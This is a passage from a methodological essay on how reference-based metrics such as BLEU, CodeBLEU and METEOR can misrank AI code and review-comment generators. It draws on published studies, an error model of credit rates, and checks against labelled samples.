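A metric can do well on both sensitivity and stability and still fail on code. In the earlier example, the developer's line is the original, the reversed line is the damaged version and the renamed line is the harmless edit. BLEU has a sensitivity of 1, because the damaged line scores lower, and a stability of 0, because renaming lowers the score from 1 to 0. CodeBLEU, with the weights its designers recommend, has a sensitivity of 1 and a stability of 0.89. But its score drops by 0.11 for the harmless edit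 and by only 0.02 for the fatal one, a problem that sensitivity misses because it measures only whether the score falls, not by how much.

### Class-level metrics and near-duplicates

Programmers have long used suites of metrics to describe code quality without a reference. In *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026) checked whether such metrics measure what their names suggest. They started with 96 metrics from three commercial and research tools that analyse Java classes, and kept 63 that are said to measure size, cohesion (how well the parts of a class belong together), inheritance or coupling (how much classes depend on each other).

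Their method was factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many measures. They explored the structure on 1,279 classes from one project, Apache Maven, then tested it on 22 other projects:

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reflected the intended construct | 24 |
| Reflected none of the constructs | 10 |
| Reflected the wrong construct | 10 |
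| Only weakly reflected the construct in the second stage | 10 |
| Too closely correlated with other metrics to analyse | 9 |

A metric's name turned out to be a poor guide to what it adds. Two tools' measurements of how deep a class sits in its inheritance tree correlated at only 0.27, although they should be identical. Two differently named inheritance metrics from a single tool matched perfectly, and one well-known cohesion metric reflected size instead.

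Arif and colleagues warn that overly similar metrics can create "the illusion of convergent validity". All three of their cohesion metrics are variants of one formula, so their agreement is weak evidence that the formula captures cohesion. The same warning applies to BLEU and CodeBLEU, because CodeBLEU contains BLEU, and to some of the 24 metrics that did well, because the size factor includes very similar counts of lines and statements.

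They advise against averaging metrics, because metrics differ in their distributions and in how strongly they reflect the hidden variable being measured. They recommend factor scores, which weight each metric by its relationship to that variable. But factor scores would not solve the problem for reference-based metrics. Factor analysis extracts whatever the metrics have in common, and overlap metrics all depend on the developer's arbitrary choices in the reference. The analysis could therefore produce a strong factor that an evaluator labels "correctness" when it measures closeness to one answer.

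### Correctness and quality in C#

Low correlations between metrics should be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, had four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt 85 short HumanEval tasks in C#. They ran tests on the 340 solutions and gave each one a quality score from 0 to 100. The correlation between correctness and quality was 0.075. They conclude that the two are "empirically orthogonal", meaning unrelated, and that pass rates alone are not enough to choose a model.

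The quality score is the average of five components, and one of them is correctness. That overlap pushes the correlation up, so correctness must be even less positively related to the other four. (The paper describes the fifth component as runtime performance in one place and as a "professionalism" score for documentation and null checks in another, which makes the average harder to interpret.)

However, only 16 of the 340 solutions counted as failures, and a correlation is small when one of the variables hardly varies. If we treat each solution as either passing or failing, a correlation of 0.075 means that passing solutions scored about 0.35 standard deviations higher on quality. With equal numbers of passes and failures, the same gap would give a correlation of about 0.17. That is still weak, but the published figure is small partly because the tasks were easy.

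Reporting correctness and quality separately makes sense, since a convoluted function can pass every test. But discriminant evidence is only half of what Campbell and Fiske require, because a quality score that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero with correctness. To show that their score measures quality, the researchers would need it to agree with another measure of quality, such as ratings from developers who maintain C# code. They plan to have experts set the weights, but have not yet done so.

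### Suites for log statements

Evaluators can score each part of a log statement separately, so using several metrics is standard in research on log generation. In *Larger Is Not Always Better*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) removed log statements from ten large Java projects and scored the models' replacements on position, severity level, variables and text. For level, they report both exact accuracy and a score that gives partial credit for a nearby level. They also had three language models rate each complete statement from 0 to 3.

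Here are two of the systems, a small open model that they fine-tuned on these projects and a larger commercial model that they did not. Both saw a similar example in the prompt:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, fine-tuned | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| Level | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| Variables, exact match | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Text, BLEU out of 100 | about 24 | 17.4 |
| Judges' average, out of 3 | 1.506 | 1.489 |

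The small model's BLEU is almost 40% higher, but the judges' average is only about 1% higher. The gap in the judges' scores doesn't seem to be larger among correctly placed statements. Even if every misplaced statement scored 0, the rest would average about 2.27 and 2.26. Fine-tuning may have taught the small model how these projects phrase their messages, which would raise BLEU much more than the judges' scores.

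The judges' scores are not independent evidence, however. The judges saw the developer's statement, and their instructions reserve the top score for one that matches it. An equally useful message about something else could therefore lose points on every row of the table. All three judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the models being compared.

Separate scores can also cover different outputs. Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder put only 3.4% of statements in the right position, but its level accuracy was 59.8%. Zhong and colleagues define both as shares of all 3,003 test cases, but the numbers fit a calculation in which the level score covers only correctly placed statements. 3.4% of 3,003 cases is 102, and 61 of 102 is 59.8%. Fine-tuning raised level accuracy only to 68.5%, while the share of cases with both the position and the level right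 rose from 2% to 43%.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *AUCAD*, tried to make one part of such a suite more tolerant. Because developers have different habits with severity levels, they report both strict accuracy and an adjusted version that counts a mismatch as wrong only if evidence from past log-related issues suggests that the level would have to be changed. Under the adjusted version, a model that chooses "debug" where the developer chose "info" gets credit.

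For Llama 3.1 on one test set, strict accuracy was 50.3% and adjusted accuracy was 71.4%, so about two fifths of the strict mismatches were acceptable under the looser rule. Fine-tuning raised strict accuracy to 52.9% but lowered adjusted accuracy slightly, to 70.8%. Both scores are needed to see that the model agreed with developers more often after fine-tuning, but that a larger share of its remaining mismatches were serious.

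The looser rule probably accepts some real mistakes too. One example issue from Zhang and colleagues is a request to raise several messages from "debug" to "info" because too little appeared in the logs. Adjusted accuracy would give full credit to a model that left those messages at "debug".

Some researchers evaluating generated logging statements added scores for variables because they doubted that BLEU could judge the message text fairly. These scores help catch a message that reads well but records the wrong value. But the variables counted as correct are still the ones the developer logged, so the new scores, like BLEU, can penalize a statement that usefully records something else.

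### Profiles and composites

An evaluator with several scores can report them side by side, as a profile, or combine them into one number, a composite. A composite gives readers a simple ranking, but someone has to choose the weights. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, chose a profile for their benchmark of 185 Python tasks because "any weighting would encode a preference we cannot justify from the data". Four of their seven models had these results:

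| Model | Correct solutions | Style violations per 100 lines | The same, without whitespace violations | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.9% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 5.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.8% | 44.50 | 0.57 | 5.50 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 16.85 | 4.64 | 4.80 |

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the code, so lower is simpler. GPT-4o wrote the simplest code of the four models but solved the fewest tasks. Siddeeq and colleagues compare style and complexity only on the 120 tasks that every model solved under both prompts. This makes the comparison fair because every model is scored on the same tasks, but the results describe only the easier ones.

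If the percentage of correct solutions and 100 minus the style violations were averaged into one score, GPT-4o would get 85 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would get 76. Haiku would rank higher only if correctness had more than 74% of the weight. But almost all of Haiku's violations are stray spaces, mostly on blank lines. If stray spaces aren't counted for either model, equal weights give Haiku 98 and GPT-4o 91. The ranking depends more on whether these invisible spaces count than on anything else about the two models' style, which a reader couldn't tell from the composite score alone.

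Some composite scores are better justified, such as the one Dibia and colleagues proposed. It works as a rule about which measure applies, so similarity can't override a test result.

Another option is to fit the weights to people's judgements, though this can't add information that none of the metrics contains. AutoMetrics has a language model write new evaluation criteria, adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict human feedback. It needs fewer than 100 ratings. With the better of two judge models, its Kendall correlation with people's verdicts on product descriptions was 0.38, against 0.19 for the best existing metric. On code completion, where the feedback was whether programmers had accepted a suggestion, the same set-up's correlation was only 0.145, against 0.138 for the best existing metric.

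### The most flattering metric

A profile lets readers decide how to weight the metrics, but it also gives authors several results to choose from. If a paper compares a new system with an equally good one on seven independent metrics, the new system will lead on at least one of them more than 99% of the time. It will have a statistically significant lead on at least one about 16% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold. A paper that highlights that metric in its abstract misleads readers, even though the result it reports is true.

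Correlated metrics make it harder for authors to pick one that favors their system, since a system that loses on BLEU will usually lose on CodeBLEU too. More varied metrics are more informative but also give authors more choice. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found weak and even negative correlations between the rankings that different metrics produce within the same benchmark, so authors can often find a metric on which their system does well.

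In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and 20 colleagues (2025) require researchers to explain why each metric suits their study and to discuss its reliability and validity, especially construct validity. Researchers must not justify a metric only by pointing out that earlier papers used it, an argument that accounts for much of BLEU's use in code research.

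Authors should also define what they are trying to measure. They should report established metrics so that others can compare results, and add other metrics where appropriate. Because models give different answers on different runs, authors should repeat experiments and report how the results vary. They should sort failures into categories to see whether low scores come from the ability being tested or from something else, such as the required output format. When several people or repeated runs of a judge score the same output, the guidelines recommend showing the spread of scores for each item, since an average can hide systematic disagreement.

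Reporting established metrics only partly limits selective emphasis. BLEU, ROUGE-L and exact match are all established, so a paper can still lead with whichever makes its results look best. Authors can prevent this by naming their main metric, and what it is meant to measure, before they see any results.

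## Comparing systems instead of reading absolute scores

Choosing the main metric in advance prevents selective reporting, but a single-reference metric will still give valid alternatives too little credit. Researchers who accept this often claim only that the better system should still score higher, even though the scores may be too low for every system. This is comparative framing, which draws conclusions from differences between systems' scores and not from the level of any score.

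The error model for a rule that accepts or rejects outputs, S = qc + (1 − q)f, shows when the argument works. Suppose systems A and B have the same credit rate c and the same false credit rate f. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

$$S_A - S_B = (q_A - q_B)(c - f)$$

If valid outputs are marked correct at a higher rate (c) than invalid ones (f), the system with more valid outputs gets the higher score, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either rate. The gap between the scores is smaller than the true gap, though. If 60% of A's outputs and 50% of B's are valid, with c at 0.5 and f at 0.05 for both systems, the scores are 0.32 and 0.275, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 4.5 points.

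A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator who could recognise every valid output would need about 385 tasks. With this score, the evaluator would need about 1,600. (Both figures assume that A's result on a task is independent of B's.)

### When the credit rates differ

Now suppose that f is 0 for both systems but c differs. A produces 60% valid outputs and has a c of 0.70, so it scores 0.42. B produces 70% valid outputs but has a c of 0.50, so it scores 0.35, which is 7 points lower than A even though B is the better system.

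The general formula, with bars for the average of the two systems' values, separates the true difference from the two distortions:

$$S_A - S_B = (q_A - q_B)(\bar c - \bar f) + \bar q\,(c_A - c_B) + (1-\bar q)(f_A - f_B)$$

In the example, the first term is −0.06 because A really is worse. The second is 0.65 × 0.20 = +0.13, which more than cancels it.

The weights in this formula depend on how good the systems are. If 90% of outputs are valid, a 10-point difference in c changes the gap by 9 points, while the same difference in f changes it by only 1. For very weak systems, a difference in f matters more than one in c. As models improve, unequal credit rates therefore distort comparisons more, and competing models may also be closer in true quality.

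Treating the scores as lower bounds doesn't help. With f at 0, at least 42% of A's outputs and at least 35% of B's are valid. But a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher value, and B still has more valid outputs.

The same algebra applies to BLEU and other graded scores if c and f stand for the average scores of a system's valid and invalid outputs. A system whose valid answers happen to be worded like the developer's will have a higher c on BLEU.

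### What makes the credit rates unequal

The most obvious cause is fine-tuning, which can teach a model how the reference developers phrase things. This may have happened with the small model that wrote log statements. A general model that works from a prompt may solve a task equally well without learning their phrasing.

The results for short Python snippets in *Out of the BLEU* fit this explanation. One of the systems, TranX, was a small model trained on the dataset, while Codex saw only three examples in its prompt. The best version of TranX had a BLEU of 33.1 and Codex had 33.0, but programmers who graded the snippets for helpfulness gave TranX an average of 40 out of 100 and Codex 60. Codex scored about 10 points higher than TranX on the character-based metric chrF, so part of the problem is specific to BLEU.

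Memorised references have the opposite effect on general models. The researchers wanted to test Codex on classes for the card game Hearthstone, but it reproduced the reference answers, sometimes several from the test set in one run, so they left Codex out. It would have got credit for arbitrary details that no other system could guess, as did the models that recalled developers' patches for SWE-bench Verified.

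Length also affects how systems rank. Suppose a developer's review comment has 20 tokens, all different, and a model writes a 100-token reply that contains the comment word for word. Only a fifth of the reply's tokens match, so its BLEU is 0.19. Its ROUGE-L, which balances precision and recall, is 0.33. Its METEOR is about 0.71 in the original version, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. A verbose system can therefore score lower than a terse one on BLEU and higher on METEOR, even if both make exactly the developer's point.

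An experiment with a single system shows how large this effect can be. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RevAgent, in which five fine-tuned agents each comment on one kind of issue, such as bugs or logging, and a sixth picks the best comment. In one variant, the sixth agent merges the suitable comments instead. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, merging cut BLEU from 8.7 to 4.4 but raised METEOR from 13.1 to 15.6 and embedding similarity from 48.6 to 50.0. The 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. With Llama 3, all four similarity scores fell, so merging doesn't always help on the more lenient metrics.

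### Review comments from fine-tuned and prompted models

Li and colleagues also compare RevAgent with existing systems, and the ranking of two of these depends on the metric. CodeReviewer is a fairly small model pre-trained for code review. TufanoLLM prompts a general model to identify the kind of issue and then write a comment. With Llama 3, TufanoLLM scores far below CodeReviewer on BLEU (2.83 against 7.36) but above it on embedding similarity (34.52 against 30.85). CodeReviewer also leads on ROUGE-L and METEOR, so counting metrics would favor it three to one.

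These four metrics all use the developer's comment as the reference, so they can't settle which system is better. Fortunately, Li and colleagues also asked two experienced Java developers to rate comments on 384 code changes from 1 to 5. The raters didn't know which system had written a comment, and they could give credit to reasonable comments that differed from the developer's. This part of the study used DeepSeek-Coder instead of Llama 3 for every system except CodeReviewer:

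| System | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Readability, rated | Accuracy, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAgent | 8.61 | 48.35 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| LLaMA-Reviewer (fine-tuned) | 7.60 | 43.78 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| CodeReviewer (fine-tuned) | 7.36 | 30.85 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TufanoLLM (prompted) | 4.40 | 37.05 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| CodeAgent (prompted agents) | 4.39 | 4.68 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The raters found TufanoLLM and CodeReviewer equally accurate and TufanoLLM slightly more readable. BLEU turned this near-tie into a large lead for CodeReviewer.

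In the last two rows, TufanoLLM and CodeAgent have almost the same BLEU, but the raters thought CodeAgent was much worse. In one example, CodeAgent responded to a bug by apologising that it couldn't write a manual. Few of its comments were good, so its c may not have been unusually high, but it clearly got too much credit for the bad ones.

BLEU ranked the three fine-tuned systems in the right order but was much less informative about how far apart they were. LLaMA-Reviewer led CodeReviewer by only 0.24 BLEU points, although the raters scored it 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale.

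A newer dataset shows the same split between metrics with stronger general models. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SeRe*, collected 6,732 review comments about security and used 4,788 of them to test systems that write comments. These are four of the results, all out of 100:

| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Reviewer, prefix-tuned | 3.67 | 10.25 | 8.62 | 23.50 |
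| CodeReviewer | 3.15 | 7.73 | 5.53 | 22.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.98 | 5.87 | 13.70 | 39.82 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.89 | 5.37 | 13.43 | 38.76 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned systems have learned the usual format of review comments, while the general models vary their wording more but keep the meaning. They also note that the general models often write long replies. The 100-token example would lead us to expect this pattern of low BLEU and ROUGE-L with high METEOR. Adding two example comments from other projects to the prompt didn't raise BLEU, and DeepSeek's BLEU fell to 0.81.

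Nobody rated the comments in this comparison, so we don't know which systems were more useful. The general models' lead on METEOR could be partly undeserved, because a reply that raises six issues has more chances to include the developer's words than a reply that raises one. A more lenient metric can replace a bias against long outputs with a bias in their favour.

### A translation system that BLEU ranked sixth

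Translation researchers found this problem soon after they adopted BLEU. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, examined a 2005 competition in Arabic-to-English translation. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU.

Six of the seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted were statistical systems trained on the same collection of translated texts, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. For the seventh, English speakers chose among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and edited the result, which didn't require knowing Arabic. Their wording was good but less predictable. One of their sentences has "will not attend" and "interfering" where a reference has "would boycott" and "meddling". The judges gave that sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, meaning how much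 of the reference's content it conveyed. Another entry's translation of the same sentence got 3 and 2, although it had about as many matches with the references.

Across all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings and 0.2% of the variation in fluency ratings. Without the edited entry, it explained 87% and 74%. Six points are too few for a precise estimate, but including one unusual system almost eliminated a strong relationship.

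Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested the explanation with fully automatic systems. They compared Systran, which translates by hand-written rules, with a statistical system. They trained the statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data so that its BLEU score would be only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges then rated translations of 300 French sentences, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran.

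They suggest that BLEU may be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems. In the error model, similar systems are more likely to share c and f. Two versions of one model that differ in a training setting are good candidates for such a comparison, but a fine-tuned model and a prompted one are not. But the outputs have to be similar, not just the systems' designs. RevAgent is almost the same system with and without merging, yet its comments differ enough in length to halve BLEU.

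### How large a lead has to be

Even when two systems are similar, a small lead may be due to chance or may not matter to people. *Out of the BLEU* tried to determine how large a lead must be to be meaningful. It tested BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, chrF, CodeBLEU and RUBY on two Python datasets. The first, CoNaLa, consists of Stack Overflow questions, most with one-line answers, and the paper ran five models on its 472 distinct test questions. The second has 66 test descriptions of Hearthstone cards, each of which a model has to turn into a Python class. Besides Codex, only two models were publicly available for this dataset.

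Programmers graded the outputs and the reference answers from 0 (irrelevant to the problem) to 4 (solves it), without knowing where each snippet came from. Each CoNaLa output received about 4.5 grades and each Hearthstone output received 4. The researchers considered this too few to test the metrics on single snippets, so they compared whole models.

Five models make only ten pairs, so the researchers created synthetic models. They took one model's outputs and replaced the worst-graded 1% with the best-graded answers any model had given to the same questions. They repeated this for 3%, 5% and so on up to 30%, and also did the reverse, replacing good outputs with bad ones. Together with the original models, the synthetic models made 3,321 pairs on CoNaLa and 435 on Hearthstone without further grading.

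The researchers used a paired bootstrap to test whether A's lead over B could be chance. They drew tasks at random from the test set with replacement, so some tasks appeared several times and others not at all, and scored both models on the same draw. They repeated this 1,000 times and considered A's lead significant if it was ahead in at least 95% of the draws. Using the same tasks for both models keeps either from getting an easier draw. The method also works for BLEU, whose score for a whole test set isn't an average of scores for single outputs.

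The researchers applied the same test to the human grades. They counted a disagreement if only the metric or only the graders showed a significant lead, or if the two showed leads in opposite directions. Here is how often each metric disagreed with the graders on CoNaLa, by the size of the lead on a 100-point scale:

| Metric | No significant lead | Under 2 points | 2 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | 10 points or more |
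|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 85.5% | 2.7% | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| METEOR | 81.5% | 4.7% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| CodeBLEU | 80.9% | 6.0% | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| RUBY | 85.9% | 6.6% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 72.0% | 6.7% | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| chrF | 64.7% | 5.2% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% |

The columns after the first include only significant leads. This makes leads under 2 points look more reliable than they are, because most BLEU differences that small were not significant and are counted in the first column. In most of the first column's pairs, the graders still preferred one of the models, so the lack of a significant lead is not evidence of a tie.

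*Out of the BLEU* recommends a lead of at least 5 points on CoNaLa and 2 points on Hearthstone before claiming with 95% certainty that people would prefer one model over another. These leads are not enough for every metric. On CoNaLa, only RUBY, ROUGE-L and chrF met the 95% standard for leads of 5 to 10 points, while BLEU was wrong 12% of the time. On Hearthstone, BLEU disagreed with the graders in 27% of pairs where its lead was 4 points or more, but ROUGE-L and chrF never disagreed with them once the lead reached 2 points.

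BLEU did poorly on Hearthstone because it scored one of the two original models significantly higher, by 5.3 points, while the graders' preference for that model was too small to be significant. All the synthetic models were derived from these two, so the same mismatch appears in many pairs.

For the same reason, neither dataset provides thousands of independent tests. The synthetic models also improve in an unusual way, by replacing some bad answers with good ones from another model. A real new system may change the style of every answer, which would alter c across the whole test set.

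The method came from a study of code summaries, short descriptions of what code does. According to *Out of the BLEU*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) had people rate five models' summaries of 383 Java snippets and added 100 synthetic models. Differences of less than 1.5 points were not statistically significant on any metric, and no metric reliably reflected human ratings for differences below 2 points. METEOR, chrF and BERTScore, the text metric on which CodeBERTScore is based, agreed best with the raters. BLEU most often showed a statistically significant lead that the raters did not confirm.

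We can't assume that 2 or 5 points is enough for current systems. The newest model in either study is an early version of Codex, and the thresholds differ even between two Python datasets in the same paper.

Such a threshold can fail when a new kind of model arrives. By 2022, researchers generally believed that differences of about 5 ROUGE points or more reflected human preferences. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of the best earlier models, even though GPT-3's scored about 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average.

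Goyal and colleagues used 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC for the human comparison. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and worst, using their own idea of a good summary. The fine-tuned models had learned the style of the references in their training data. On CNN articles, BRIO, the leading fine-tuned model, mostly copied short, specific sentences. GPT-3 wrote longer sentences (23 words on average, compared with 16) with fewer names and figures, but covered more of each article.

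A threshold protects against chance and small differences in quality, but not against unequal credit rates, because a larger gap may just reflect a larger difference in style.

### Common and differential effects

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026), a paper on comparing neural networks, distinguishes two effects of the choices analysts make before calculating a score. Each choice shifts every system's score. The common effect is the average shift. The differential effect is the variance of the shifts between systems, which is the only one of the two that can change a ranking.

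In the reversal example, using the score instead of the true share of valid outputs shifts A by −0.18 and B by −0.35. The common effect, the average of these shifts, is −0.265 and makes both systems look worse. The shifts also differ by 0.17, and this differential effect turns B's true lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.07. A differential effect can also shrink a lead without reversing the order. If both systems had a c of 0.5, their shifts would be −0.30 and −0.35, and B would keep half its lead.

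Khaous and Wisniewski studied speech rather than code. They measured how closely 27 audio representations, most of them from neural networks, reflect the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which phoneticians can determine independently. When they merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, every score rose. The average gain was 0.077, but it was 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. One strong model's lead over untrained versions of the same network fell from 0.317 to 0.224.

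Their results also give some support for comparing systems, because rankings were more stable than scores. When they ranked the representations using two random sets of 14 vowel categories, the rankings correlated at 0.93. With sets of five categories, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 when they also excluded the untrained networks and other controls. Rankings were least stable when the test was small and the systems were similar in quality.

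An evaluator can check whether single-reference scoring penalises some systems more than others by changing something that shouldn't matter and rescoring every system. The change could be normalising variable names or using a second developer's answers as the references. If a prompted model gains 10 points and a fine-tuned one gains 2, the original ranking depended partly on the developers' habits.

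It's hard to predict the result without rescoring. Khaous and Wisniewski expected how unevenly a filter removed different vowels to predict how much it would disturb comparisons, but the correlation across 15 languages was only 0.12. Equal gains wouldn't prove that c is equal, since two developers on one team may share the habits that put the prompted model at a disadvantage.

### Rankings that depend on the prompt

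A comparison can also reverse when the reference is beyond dispute. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested small open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where each question has one right letter. They asked every question with 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order, first with no solved examples in the prompt and then with two.

On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and lost by 16.6 points with them. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across the four benchmarks, the ranking reversed in 16 of 270 pairs, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of those.

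All but one of the reversals involved Llama 3.2 3B. On ARC-Easy, the reversal mostly reflected how the model handled the prompt format, more than its knowledge. The model's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when Li and Ni presented the two examples as earlier turns in a chat instead of placing them in the question.

Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding what to average. If a paper's claim names a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", the evaluator should analyse that setting separately. If the settings are interchangeable and the claim doesn't mention them, as with slightly different wordings, the evaluator should average over them. The evaluator should decide this before seeing the results.

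The next step is to calculate a confidence interval for the gap between each pair of models in each named setting. The intervals are wide enough to cover all the gaps on a benchmark at once with 95% probability, because 15 models make 105 pairs and some would otherwise appear to differ by chance. One model beats another only if the pair's intervals exclude zero in the same direction in every setting. Under this rule, 221 of the 270 pairs had a winner, compared with 254 under averaging.

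All the models must also answer the same questions with the same prompts. To show why, Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of its prompts for one side and the rest for the other, so any winner was a mistake. Their rule made this mistake in 3.6% of comparisons, and averaging over the settings made it in 18.7%.

The rule also suits code metrics. BLEU and embedding similarity measure different things, so an evaluator shouldn't average them. Under the rule, neither CodeReviewer nor TufanoLLM would be the overall winner. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling questions. If one system has a lower c on every metric, the other system can have a statistically significant lead in every setting and still be worse.

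### Checking the order on a labelled sample

Someone has to judge outputs from each system to find out whether c and f differ, because error rates measured on one system may not apply to another, as with the merge tools and the language models.

The evaluator draws the same number of outputs at random from each system, mixes them and removes anything that identifies the source. Reviewers then decide whether each output meets the task's requirements. They shouldn't see the developer's answer at first, or they may penalise the same valid alternatives as the score does. Two people should label some outputs independently so the evaluator can report how often they agree.

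With 200 labelled outputs per system, the reversal example might look like this:

| Count or rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 120 | 140 |
| Valid outputs that the score accepts | 84 | 70 |
| Invalid outputs that the score accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated c | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Estimated f | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The 95% interval for the difference in c runs from about 8 to 32 points, so the two systems clearly don't get equal credit for valid work. The evidence that B is better is weaker, because the interval for its 10-point lead in valid outputs runs from about 1 to 19.

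The evaluator can get a more precise answer from the same number of labels by using the scores for the whole benchmark. Let a be the share of accepted outputs that are valid, and r the share of rejected outputs that are valid. Then:

$$q = S a + (1-S)\,r \qquad c = \frac{S a}{q} \qquad f = \frac{S(1-a)}{1-q}$$

If the score is exact match and the references are sound, a is close to 1, and the evaluator can use nearly all the labels on rejected outputs. In the example, r is 0.31 for A and 0.54 for B, which gives the correct q values of 0.60 and 0.70. If the evaluator labels 200 rejected outputs from each system and the benchmark is large, the interval for B's lead narrows to about 4 to 16 points. With weaker references or a more lenient score, the evaluator also needs to label a sample of accepted outputs to estimate a.

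For a graded score such as BLEU, the evaluator can compare the systems' average scores on outputs that reviewers rated equally. If system A's good comments average 12 and system B's equally good comments average 5, BLEU reflects something other than quality. The same check on bad comments would reveal a system like CodeAgent, whose apologies scored nearly as high as another system's relevant comments.

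If the labels confirm the order, the evaluator can report the scores with the estimated c and f for each system. If the labels reverse the order, the evaluator should rank the systems by the labelled result instead of by score. If the interval for the difference in valid outputs includes zero, the sample is too small to determine which system is better, even if the gap in BLEU is large.
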